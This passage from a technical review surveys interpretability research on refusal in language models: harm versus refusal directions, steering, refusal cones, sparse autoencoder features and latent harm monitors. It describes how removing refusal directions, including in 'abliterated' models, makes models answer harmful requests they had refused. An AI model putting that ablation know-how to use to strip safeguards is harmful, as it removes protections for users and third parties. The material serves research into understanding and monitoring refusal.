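Steering along either direction makes the models refuse harmless instructions, so counting refusals can't tell the directions apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now calls for an agreeable word and a harmless one for a word that sounds like a refusal. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

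| Request | Without steering | Steering with the harm direction | Steering with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| make a cake | "No" | added: "Certainly" | added: "No" |
| make a bomb | "Certainly" | subtracted: "No" | added: "No" |

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the first row that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. But in the second row, the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". A direction that simply made "No" more likely would produce both results, whether or not the judgement changed. The test does show that the two directions aren't interchangeable, since adding the harm direction pushes the answer towards "Certainly" and adding the refusal direction pushes it towards "No".

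A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, which is to elicit words that mean refusal, depending on context. On this account, the direction may be a fairly shallow feature, closer to the choice of opening words than to a decision about whether to help.

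#### Does the harm direction cause refusal?

Other steering results are less consistent. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that even extreme amplification of its recognition direction did not increase refusals, although it did make models interpret ambiguous requests as harmful. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of a multilingual model, the effect of adding the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass disappeared before the output. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, did get refusals from harm steering.

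The overlap between the directions may explain some of this. With a cosine of 0.1, adding a harm vector of length $\alpha$ also moves the activation by $0.1\alpha$ along the refusal direction. A strong enough push could therefore cause refusals directly, even if no later layer used the harm signal. This effect would not appear in a study whose recognition direction has less overlap. The studies also differ in steering strength and choice of layers, so it is hard to say which factor matters most.

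### A test across fifteen models

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, checked the two-position finding without steering. They used Latent Guard, a classifier that Zhao and colleagues built from the same kind of class centres. It scores a prompt by how much closer its activation is to the harmful centre than to the harmless one, averaged over layers. They asked whether this score tracks how harmful the request is or how the particular model will respond.

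The difficulty is that a request that looks harmful gets refused more often by every model, so even a classifier that sees only the text will predict refusals to some extent. Mishra and colleagues got around this by comparing models that disagree. Take two models, A and B, and keep only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC of A's score for predicting A's refusals on these prompts, and $\pi_{BA}$ the AUROC of B's score for predicting B's refusals. Their statistic is

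$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

In this set, A refused exactly the prompts that B answered. If both scores were the same function of the text, a score that predicted A's refusals well would predict B's equally badly, and $\Pi$ would be 0. A positive value means that each model's score carries information about its own decision. For comparison, the probability that a model's first word is a typical refusal opener gives $\Pi = 0.45$. This value is well below 1 partly because the refusal labels are noisy.

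On 1,048 prompts, the median $\Pi$ for Latent Guard was 0.04 at the last instruction token (95% interval 0.02 to 0.06) and 0.23 at the last prompt token (0.19 to 0.25). A second comparison grouped prompts by label and by how many other models had refused them. Within these groups, the score at the last prompt token separated a model's refusals from its answers with an AUROC of 0.76 for harmful prompts and 0.80 for harmless ones. At the last instruction token, the AUROCs were 0.59 and 0.62.

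These results are good evidence for Zhao and colleagues' finding in many more models. However, in six of the 15 models, the score at the instruction token still separated harmless requests that the model refused from those it answered. This is a weakness because a monitor's independence from the model's decision matters most when the model refuses harmless requests.

Independence from refusal doesn't show that the model recognises harm, though. A word-count classifier doesn't use the model at all, so its $\Pi$ is 0 by construction. Zhao and colleagues reported that Latent Guard on Qwen2 classified 75% of persuasion prompts correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. But on a broader set of reworded requests, Mishra and colleagues found that a word-count classifier ranked harm better than the original Latent Guard in every model. The signal at the instruction token may therefore largely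 reflect the wording of the request.

### Why a probe's direction depends on the protocol

Llorente-Saguer measured a last-token harm direction and a max-pooled one, which takes the largest value of each coordinate over the tokens. The two directions were 73° apart on average, ranging from 63° in Gemma-3 to 78° in Qwen2.5.

Directions this far apart can both separate harmful from benign prompts. The gap between the class means along a unit vector $w$ is

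$$w \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-) = \lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and the difference of means. At 73° the gap shrinks to 29% of its full size, but d' divides it by the scatter along $w$. If the scatter shrinks as much, d' does not change. Llorente-Saguer scored each direction on the other protocol's activations and found mean AUROCs of 0.983 for the max-pooled direction and 0.940 for the last-token direction.

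The next test was to remove the last-token direction from the activations and fit new directions. Under the last-token protocol, AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40, with the largest drop in Llama-3.2, from 0.999 to 0.601. Under max-pooling of the same chat-formatted prompts it hardly changed:

| Model | Max-pooled AUROC before removal | After removal and refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.929 | 0.949 |
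| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.996 | 0.997 |

The max-pooled difference of means also kept 89% to 98% of its length after the removal. This mostly follows from the angle, because removing a direction at angle $\theta$ to a vector leaves a fraction $\sin\theta$ of the vector's length, or 96% at 73°. The refitted AUROCs are more informative because they show that prompts remain separable after the removal.

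Llorente-Saguer calls the last-token direction the refusal direction because the extraction follows Arditi and colleagues. But Llorente-Saguer chose the layer by how well the direction detected harm and did not steer with it, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose the layer by the direction's effect on refusal. With max-pooling, each coordinate can come from a different token, so the pooled vector is generally not an activation that the model computes anywhere. The 73° therefore combines the effects of position and pooling, and it isn't a direct measurement of the angle between recognising harm and refusing.

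A probe finds a direction along which one particular summary of the activations differs between two sets of prompts. Many directions fit that description, and later layers may use any of them, some combination, or none. Llorente-Saguer likewise describes the result as specific to the protocol, and leaves open whether the two protocols measure the same feature or separate ones.

#### Models without the refusal direction

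Abliterated models, which lack the refusal direction, are another way to test whether recognition is separate from refusal. If recognition depended on that direction, harmful and benign prompts should be harder to tell apart in them. Llorente-Saguer reports that AUROC stayed within 0.003 of that of the instruction-tuned versions, but the per-model results show somewhat larger differences in the two Qwen families.

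| Family | Soft-AUC, instruction-tuned | Soft-AUC, abliterated | Difference of means, instruction-tuned | Difference of means, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.961 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.979 | 0.974 | 0.964 | 0.958 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.977 |

The largest drop is only 0.014, so the harm signal survives in these models. But the protocol made this result likely. The comparison used max-pooled raw text, and in the removal test above, removing the last-token direction left the difference of means under that protocol with at least 99% of its length. A harder test would measure abliterated models at the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where the removed direction carries much more of the signal.

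### Where in the network refusal becomes predictable

If a model recognises harm before it decides to refuse, the two should become readable at different depths. Mishra and colleagues computed $\Pi$ at the last prompt token, one layer at a time. $\Pi$ was at most 0.01 in the first 30% of layers and between 0.23 and 0.26 in the last 30%. On a second set of prompts, it began to rise 40% to 50% of the way through the network. So the early layers at this position are about as independent of the model's decision as the last instruction token is.

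*Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) found a similar depth in a 64-layer Qwen model. The researchers wrote 108 propositions in three grammatical forms each and measured how early the activations revealed a prompt's form and how early they revealed whether the model would refuse. A classifier that picks the nearest class average identified the form of at least 323 of the 324 prompts from the first layer onward. A difference-of-means direction for refusal first exceeded an AUROC of 0.95 at layer 31, about 48% of the way through, and reached 0.996 to 0.998 at layers 50 to 55.

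The first layer separates the forms, as expected, because they differ in punctuation and wording. Two kinds of prompt can be cleanly separated for 30 layers before refusal becomes highly predictable, so a plot of well-separated groups in an early layer is weak evidence of what the model will do.

In its multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found that harm became linearly readable in the middle layers, where activations carry less information about the prompt's language. A language probe's accuracy fell from 99.6% at layer 1 to 40% at layer 11. At layer 11, harm directions from different Indian languages had a mean cosine of 0.95, and the cosine between the English and Indian-language directions was 0.90. The changes that produced a refusal came in later layers, along a different direction from harm. This could explain how a model detects harm equally well in several languages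 but refuses unevenly.

### Decisions that form during written reasoning

All of this assumes that the model has settled on refusing or answering by the end of the prompt. An ordinary chat model has little choice, since its first word usually begins the refusal or the answer. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its reply, so the decision can come later. (Mishra and colleagues switched this reasoning off in two of their Qwen3 models.)

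Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, 2025) tested how much the written reasoning affects refusal in four open models. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought and five replies from each chain, and an automatic grader scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). They compared the standard deviation across all 25 replies with the average standard deviation among replies that shared a chain. With just two chains, one always leading to refusal and the other always to compliance, the first would be 0.5 and the second 0.

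Fixing the chain reduced the variation in all four models. Some reduction would occur anyway, because small groups understate the standard deviation. If every reply were a fair coin toss, the average standard deviation would be about 0.49 for groups of 25 and 0.43 for groups of five. But for some prompts in every model, it fell from about 0.5 to nearly zero, far more than group size can explain. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average with the chain fixed was 0.003 over all prompts, so the reasoning almost completely determined the outcome.

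Yamaguchi and colleagues cut reasoning chains after each sentence and generated ten new continuations from every cut to find where the outcome is settled. They used 32 prompts per model, selected because different chains led to different outcomes. In a Llama model trained on the outputs of the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the variation in outcomes often dropped sharply after the first sentence. For one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning gave average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies, the variation declined gradually over the whole chain.

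The choice of prompts matters here because these are near the refusal boundary. For many other prompts, especially in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the model refused every time, whatever its reasoning, and the outcome may well have been determined before it wrote anything.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also extracted refusal directions, averaging activations over either the end of the prompt or the whole chain of thought. Removing these directions raised compliance with harmful requests in all four models, but less reliably than in chat models. Performance on harmless reasoning benchmarks also typically fell by 5% to 30%. Refusal in these models seems harder to isolate in one direction.

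### Which boundary each study measures

A probe trained on harm labels can find different boundaries depending on the token and the training set. At the last instruction token, the boundary follows properties of the request. At the last prompt token, it can follow the model's upcoming refusal instead, especially if the training prompts are harmful ones that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. Mishra and colleagues fitted linear probes at the last prompt token, using prompts labelled only by harm. On reworded requests, $\Pi$ fell from 0.25 with 100 examples per class to 0.12 with 2,000, about as low as at the last instruction token.

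Steering and removal experiments test the refusal boundary, because they record changes in behaviour. They show whether activations can cross this boundary along one chosen direction, but not its shape in other directions. The reply inversion test measures a third boundary, where the model's stated judgement changes from harmless to harmful. This boundary may not match the other two.

Sampling a model's replies to a prompt shows which side of the refusal boundary the prompt is on, but not where the boundary lies in activation space. For a reasoning model, even the side can be uncertain, because one chain of thought may lead to a refusal and another to an answer, although the activation at the end of the prompt is the same each time. The refusal boundary at that position therefore has to be defined as the surface where the probability of refusing crosses a chosen level, such as 50%.

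## How many directions control refusal

Arditi and colleagues found that one direction can be enough to control refusal. But other directions might work just as well, and a model may use different directions to decline a question it can't answer than to decline to help with a crime. Researchers have since reported different totals, largely because they counted different things.

### Refusal cones

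Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions numerically instead of averaging activations. They wanted adding more of a direction to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it to make the model answer harmful requests it had refused, without changing its replies to harmless ones. They found such directions in seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Removing one of these directions reduced refusals about as much as removing the difference of means, but did less damage to the model's other performance. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, fell 40% less on average.

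They then looked for whole regions of directions with these properties. An $N$-dimensional refusal cone is the set

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\},$$

where $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are perpendicular vectors of length one, and every direction in the set should control refusal. The coefficients can't be negative because $-b_1$ pushes against refusal, so a mixture such as $b_2 - b_1$ might have no effect. In two dimensions the cone is a quarter of the plane, and in five it is 1/32 of the space that the basis vectors span.

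Wollschläger and colleagues tested a cone by sampling 256 directions from it and measuring how much refusal fell when they removed each one. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. But as the dimension rose, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and this happened at lower dimensions in the smaller Qwen2.5 models. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much less effective at five dimensions. When the researchers picked the most effective of several sampled directions for each prompt, results in that model improved up to four dimensions and then levelled off.

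The suggested explanation for the effect of model size is that wider activations leave more room for separate directions. The width is 1,536 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested and 5,120 in the largest. But even the smallest has room for 1,536 perpendicular directions, so width alone can't explain why a cone stops at four or five dimensions.

The weakest samples are more informative than typical ones because random samples from a cone cluster near its middle. In five dimensions, a sampled direction has an average cosine of 0.84 with the central direction $(b_1 + \dots + b_5)/\sqrt{5}$, while each basis vector has a cosine of only 0.45 with it. Most samples could therefore work well even if only the central direction mattered.

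#### A cone can exist with only one underlying direction

Suppose the model refuses whenever a single score $g \cdot x$ is high enough, where $x$ is the activation and $g$ has length one. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activation raises the score by $\alpha\,(g \cdot v)$, so every direction with a positive component along $g$, which is half of all directions, makes refusal more likely. $N$ perpendicular directions can all raise the score equally, each with a cosine of $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $g$.

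Removing a direction is a harder test than adding one. Removing $v$ lowers the score by $(g \cdot v)(v \cdot x)$, which is only $1/N$ of the score if $N$ directions share the role equally and the relevant part of $x$ lies along $g$. With five such directions, adding any one of them has 45% of the effect of adding $g$, but removing it lowers the score by only 20%.

In the Qwen2.5 family, nearly all directions in the higher-dimensional cones still induced refusal when added, although many did little when removed. We would expect this gradual weakening with dimension if there were a single underlying direction, so a five-dimensional cone is compatible with there being only one.

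Some better evidence for several mechanisms comes from Gemma 2 2B. A few different directions from the four-dimensional cone changed the outcome on more prompts than the same number of replies sampled at random with a single direction removed. This suggests that different directions matter for different prompts. The advantage disappeared with many samples, as random variation in the replies mattered more.

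### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, removing $v$ from an activation leaves its component along $r$ unchanged:

$$r \cdot \big(x - (v \cdot x)\,v\big) = r \cdot x - (v \cdot x)(r \cdot v) = r \cdot x.$$

This holds only at the layer where the removal happens. Later layers compute their outputs from the altered activation. If the amount that one of them adds along $r$ depends on the component along $v$, removing $v$ will also reduce the component along $r$ from that layer onward.

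Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ satisfy it if, at every layer $l$ in a chosen set,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu),$$

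where $x^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ is the activation when the model runs with $\mu$ removed throughout. In words, removing either direction doesn't change how strongly the other appears in the activations.

The search produced several directions that were approximately independent of the difference of means and of each other. Removing any one of them affected refusal more than removing a random direction, but each new direction had less effect than the ones before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference of means. Combining difference-of-means directions from several layers gave no such improvement.

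Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Their condition for independence is somewhat weaker than this conclusion, because it covered only the last token of harmful instructions in the first 90% of layers. Two directions could have no effect on each other through those layers and still contribute to the same decision in the final layers.

The search also used the same target replies for every direction. The researchers had generated the refusals and harmful answers among these targets by steering with the difference of means, so the search probably favours directions that reproduce the effects of that steering. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that shared targets may hide distinct mechanisms, and that other regions of activation space may also control refusal.

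### Directions for different kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues computed a separate difference of means for each of 11 kinds of refusal, with at least 32 prompts per class. Six kinds concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Two concern the model's abilities, covering requests it can't carry out and "humanizing" requests that treat it as a person. Two concern requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer, and the last is over-refusal on XSTest.

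In Gemma 2 9B, typical cosines between these directions were 0.4 to 0.6. The highest was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes, and the lowest was −0.06, between over-refusal and incomplete requests. The directions formed two clusters. Cosines averaged 0.71 among the seven safety and over-refusal directions, 0.64 among the other four, and 0.42 between the clusters.

Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences. When Joad and colleagues drew new sets of 32 prompts per class from the same category, the resulting directions had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99 with each other.

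The typical cosine, near 0.5, is also weak evidence for a shared refusal direction, because unrelated categories of refused prompt could produce it. Ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of benign prompts. If the average activations for the benign prompts and for two kinds of refused prompt are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two refusal directions are the sides that meet at the benign corner, so the angle between them is 60° and their cosine is 0.5.

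The source of the prompts may also affect the cosines. The benign prompts came from the WildGuardMix dataset and five of the categories came from CoCoNot, so those five directions include any difference in style between the two datasets. The direction for CoCoNot's safety category had cosines of 0.55 to 0.72 with those for the four non-safety categories, all from CoCoNot, while the direction for WildGuardMix's safety prompts had cosines of only 0.13 to 0.31 with the same four.

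#### Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled the wording more tightly by using sets of four prompts that shared a topic and format. For instance, one prompt might ask for a fictional person's phone number, and another for the number of a real, sensitive target. Each of these two prompts had a control, a slightly edited version that was answerable or benign. The researchers kept 213 sets in which all six test models refused and answered as intended. Three of the models were ordinary chat models, and the other three were copies trained further on both kinds of refusal.

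The knowledge-refusal and safety-refusal directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. Even if the two kinds of control had the same average activation, the cosine would be only about 0.5 if the two refusal averages were as far from each other as from the control average, so these values are better evidence of a shared component. Choosing the best layer raises them somewhat.

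Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part, which lies along the line midway between the two directions, and a remainder. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, but this measure makes the overlap look larger than it is. The length equals $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, where $c$ is the cosine between the directions, so it would be 0.71 even if they were perpendicular.

Probes transferred unevenly between the two kinds of refusal. A probe trained on the safety prompts separated the knowledge prompts with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on the knowledge prompts separated the safety prompts with 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above guessing. A high cosine similarity between two average differences therefore doesn't mean the probe boundaries are interchangeable.

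#### Steering along each direction

Joad and colleagues steered with each of their 11 directions on 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 benign ones. Without steering, the model refused half of each group by design. At the highest strength in Gemma, every direction made the model refuse nearly every prompt, so the directions are easier to tell apart at lower strengths. Each cell in the table below gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of benign prompts refused.

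| Direction from | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| help with crimes | 0.98 / 0.66 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| unqualified advice | 0.98 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| humanizing requests | 0.95 / 0.38 | 1.00 / 0.66 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| incomplete requests | 0.92 / 0.38 | 0.94 / 0.47 | 0.98 / 0.88 |

The humanizing direction at strength 60 gives almost the same result as the crime direction at strength 30. This supports Joad and colleagues' claim that the directions follow a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal at different rates. A single score $g \cdot x$ would produce this pattern, because a direction with a smaller component along $g$ needs a larger $\alpha$ for the same effect.

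The match is only approximate. The model refused 98% of harmful prompts with both the crime direction at strength 30 and the incomplete-request direction at strength 100, but it also refused 66% of benign prompts with the first and 88% with the second. The results at strength 10 are harder to interpret, because over-refusal was 20% to 29% for all 11 directions, well below the 50% without steering, although the paper describes over-refusal as rising with strength.

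#### Refusals that remain after removal

Removing a direction separates the kinds of refusal more clearly. Joad and colleagues removed one safety-derived direction from Gemma and tested it on 47 prompts per category, all of which it had originally refused. Refusal rates fell to between 0% and 15% in the six safety categories and to 4% for over-refusal prompts, but only to between 34% and 45% in the four non-safety categories.

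The paper summarises the non-safety remainder across three models as roughly 0.3 to 0.5, but two of the 12 values are much lower, 0.11 in Llama 3 8B and 0.15 in Qwen-7B, both for incomplete requests. The comparison is also less exact for those two models, because Joad and colleagues selected the prompts by Gemma's behaviour and the other models may not have refused them all.

The Gemma results are hard to explain with a single score fed by a single direction. If every refusal depended on the safety direction, removing it should have affected the non-safety categories about as much as the safety ones.

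A second removal test is harder to interpret. On a common pool of refused prompts, removing any one of the 11 category directions changed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals. In the main results, removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories changed 81%, which the paper presents as evidence of a shared core. But according to the appendix, 81% was the best of five random draws with extra filtering of the prompts. The plain mixture averaged 46%.

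The appendix also compares two directions from WildGuardMix, with 32 prompts per class. Removing one changed 2% of Gemma's refusals, and removing the other changed 76%. The result evidently depends heavily on which prompts go into the average, so the weak effect of a category's direction may be poor evidence about the category.

### Evidence from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder offers a way to break a refusal direction into smaller parts. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) describes it as a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct activations while most of its units stay inactive. The reconstruction is a weighted sum

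$$\hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is a fixed direction and $z_j$ is zero for most $j$ on any given input. Researchers call each unit $j$ a latent or a feature, and try to work out what it represents from the text that activates it.

Joad and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B by how much more often each fired on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. They report that 893 features at layer 20 were in the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds of refusal. They call these features a reusable core, and describe a tail of other features specific to particular topics and styles.

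That count conflicts with the paper's pairwise figures for the same layer, where two of the categories share only 767 of their top 1,000 features. Even the pairwise figures may overstate the overlap. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) used an autoencoder that activates about 91 features at a time, at the same layer of the same model. Over a limited set of prompts, many features may never fire. If fewer than 1,000 features fire more often on refused prompts, tied features would fill the rest of each list, and perhaps the same ones every time.

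Steering gave stronger evidence for common features. Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of just ten top features per category. At the highest strength, steering Gemma with these averages made it refuse 71% to 100% of harmful prompts and 65% to 100% of benign ones. The original directions produced a similar trade-off. Random sets of features had much weaker effects.

The meanings of individual features are less certain. GPT-4 labelled one shared feature "Missing-input/external-content requests" on the combined data but "Malware and doxxing requests" on crime prompts. The feature may respond to several things, or the label may depend on which prompts GPT-4 was given.

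Khindkar and Povarova removed features selected for one kind of refusal and measured the effect on another. They used both harmful requests and questions about the model itself, such as a request for its system prompt. Gemma refused all of these before any features were removed.

| Removed features | Harmful requests refused | Questions about itself refused |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| 250 features for harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
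| 250 features for questions about itself | 95% | 35% |

The separation is clean, but Khindkar and Povarova used only 10 prompts per category to choose the features and 10 to 20 to test them. Most of the drop in the last row was also a change in phrasing, with vaguer deflections replacing formal refusals. Only 10% of the replies were neither a formal refusal nor a deflection.

### Harm subconcepts

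A model might have separate directions for weapons, scams and hate speech even if it refuses all three in the same way. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one for each category of harm. They mainly used the output of the attention step rather than the residual stream.

To see how many dimensions the 55 weight vectors spanned, they put the vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. The effective rank $K$ is the smallest number of these directions whose squared singular values add up to a chosen share $\tau$ of the total:

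$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2 \;\ge\; \tau\,\big(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2\big).$$

With $\tau = 0.95$, $K$ was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. If 55 vectors of equal length all had pairwise cosines of 0.5, $K$ would be 50. For $K$ to be 1, the cosines would have to be about 0.95, so the 55 probes must be nearly copies of one another in those layers.

The training data could explain why. Each probe used ten harmful prompts, all from one dataset, and ten ordinary instructions from Alpaca as the safe examples. Any difference in style between the two datasets would appear in all 55 probes, and could easily outweigh the differences between types of harm. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of the ten words that most strongly activated them, including "Halifax" and "spokesman", which fits this explanation. When Shah and colleagues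 clustered the weight vectors, the clusters didn't match the broader harm categories.

More than one direction can carry information about harm even when the rank is 1. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained. Mean accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87, so at least one more direction separated the same prompts. Each probe had 20 prompts, so the test data was about two prompts' worth of text. Average accuracy on prompts from other datasets was 0.65.

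These probes also measure the recognition of harm, which is different from control over refusal. Removing the dominant direction barely changed the model's share of safe replies on JailbreakBench, which went from 89% to 91%. Removing all 55 directions also gave 91%. But steering against the dominant direction raised the share to as much as 100%, so the direction can influence replies when the steering is strong enough.

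### One control knob and several directions

Joad and colleagues describe steering as a single control knob, because every direction moves the refusal rate in much the same way. This seems to conflict with the geometry, but a refusal rate can only go up or down, so it can measure only one dimension of behaviour. Their automatic classifier also counted some requests for clarification as refusals, though human annotators disagreed, which makes several ways of not answering look like one behaviour.

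Differences between the directions appear once the measurement includes the reason for refusing. Joad and colleagues sorted steered replies to 25 harmful prompts per direction by the reason given. In Gemma, all replies under the humanizing direction cited the model's limitations, 88% under the crime direction cited safety, and 76% under the incomplete-request direction treated the request as unclear. The pattern was less clear in Llama, where safety was the most common reason under the humanizing direction.

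The prompts used to build each direction differ in topic as well as in the reason for refusal, so Joad and colleagues rewrote some of them to change the reason but keep the topic. They rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, and a direction rebuilt from these prompts raised the number of refusals that cited such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Rewriting the safety prompts as unclear requests had no such effect. The directions therefore seem to reflect the reason for refusal to some extent, not only the topic.

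Khindkar and Povarova changed the wording of a model's refusals while mostly preserving its decision to refuse. They steered the model with a harmful-request direction on ten questions about itself, all of which it already refused to answer. Words about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same strength produced at most 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time. In the reverse experiment, steering with a self-reference direction on harmful requests increased the frequency of phrases such as "as a language model" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens.

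Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and later specifies why. In their models, the shared direction promoted words such as "sorry", and the difference between the two directions separated words about availability from words about law and privacy. The part specific to knowledge refusals became visible mainly in the last layers. But activations usually grow with depth, and the researchers did not rescale them, so some of the late separation may only reflect their larger size.

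Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, looked for the smallest number of directions that gives full control of refusal. They call a behaviour $t$-dimensional if both inducing and suppressing it improve up to $t$ directions and then level off. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, refusal of harmful requests was one-dimensional by this definition. Several methods of extracting the direction gave different vectors that worked about equally well. This is compatible with Wollschläger and colleagues' cones, because one direction can be enough even if many different directions would each work.

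Wang and colleagues got a different result when they instructed the model to refuse everything, including harmless questions. Five directions did not reliably control that behaviour. However, they extracted these directions from the ends of finished replies and the safety directions from the ends of prompts, so five directions from a better position might have been enough.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly reports that explaining 80% of the variance in activations took more principal components for refusals of benign requests than for refusals of harmful ones. The number of components reflects how many ways the activations differ from prompt to prompt, and many of those differences may not affect refusal.

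A single direction may seem to control safety refusals partly because the refusals are so repetitive. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) broke one model's refusal direction into autoencoder features and traced the direction's causal effect to a single feature, out of 32,768, that promotes the first word of the model's refusals. If a model opens nearly every refusal in the same way, one direction that controls the opening will control most refusals.

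*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) studied the effect of varying the opening phrases of refusals. It measured the stable rank of refusal activations relative to benign ones, $\sum_k \sigma_k^2 / \sigma_1^2$, which is 1 if they all lie along one line. Training on more diverse opening phrases could raise the stable rank and make removing a single direction less effective at suppressing refusal. The number of directions that control refusal may therefore depend on the refusals a developer trained on, and could differ between two models with the same architecture.

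## Intrinsic dimension and manifold capacity

A refusal direction describes the shift between two classes of activations, but not the size or shape of the cloud each class forms. Two measures from outside safety research describe these clouds. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud locally. Manifold capacity measures how easily a hyperplane separates two clouds after a random projection to far fewer dimensions.

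### The Two-NN estimator

A rolled-up sheet of paper is a two-dimensional object in three-dimensional space. In the same way, activations with 4,096 entries may vary in only a few dozen independent ways around any one point. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced a method for estimating that number from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. The method, Two-NN, has four steps:

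1. For each of the $n$ points, find the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to its second-nearest.
2. Divide $r_2$ by $r_1$. The ratio is never below 1.
3. Take the logarithm of each ratio and add the logarithms up.
4. Divide $n$ by this sum:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1})}.$$

If the average log ratio is 0.05, the estimated dimension is 1/0.05 = 20, and a typical second neighbour is about 5% farther away than the first. An average of 0.5 would give a dimension of 2. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula as the maximum-likelihood version of the method. Facco and colleagues instead fitted a straight line to the sorted ratios and used its slope.

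The method works because the volume of a ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions grows as $r^d$. If points are evenly spread around a given point, the chance that its second neighbour is more than $x$ times as far away as its first is $x^{-d}$. The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away a quarter of the time in two dimensions, but only about once in a million times in 20 dimensions. The log of the ratio between the two distances averages $1/d$, which gives the formula. Packing the points more tightly shrinks both distances by the same factor, so the density cancels out and only has to be roughly even as far as the second neighbour.

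Facco and colleagues tested the estimator on artificial datasets of 2,500 points. The estimate was 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet. It was only 6.05 for a 20-dimensional cloud with many outliers, because a few very large ratios dominated the fit. Discarding the largest 10% of the ratios raised this estimate to 22.16 and barely changed the other two.

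### Sample size, duplicates and scale

If the ratios were independent, the standard error of the estimate would be about $\hat{d}/\sqrt{n}$. An estimate of 20 from 100 prompts would therefore have a standard error of about 2 even in this ideal case.

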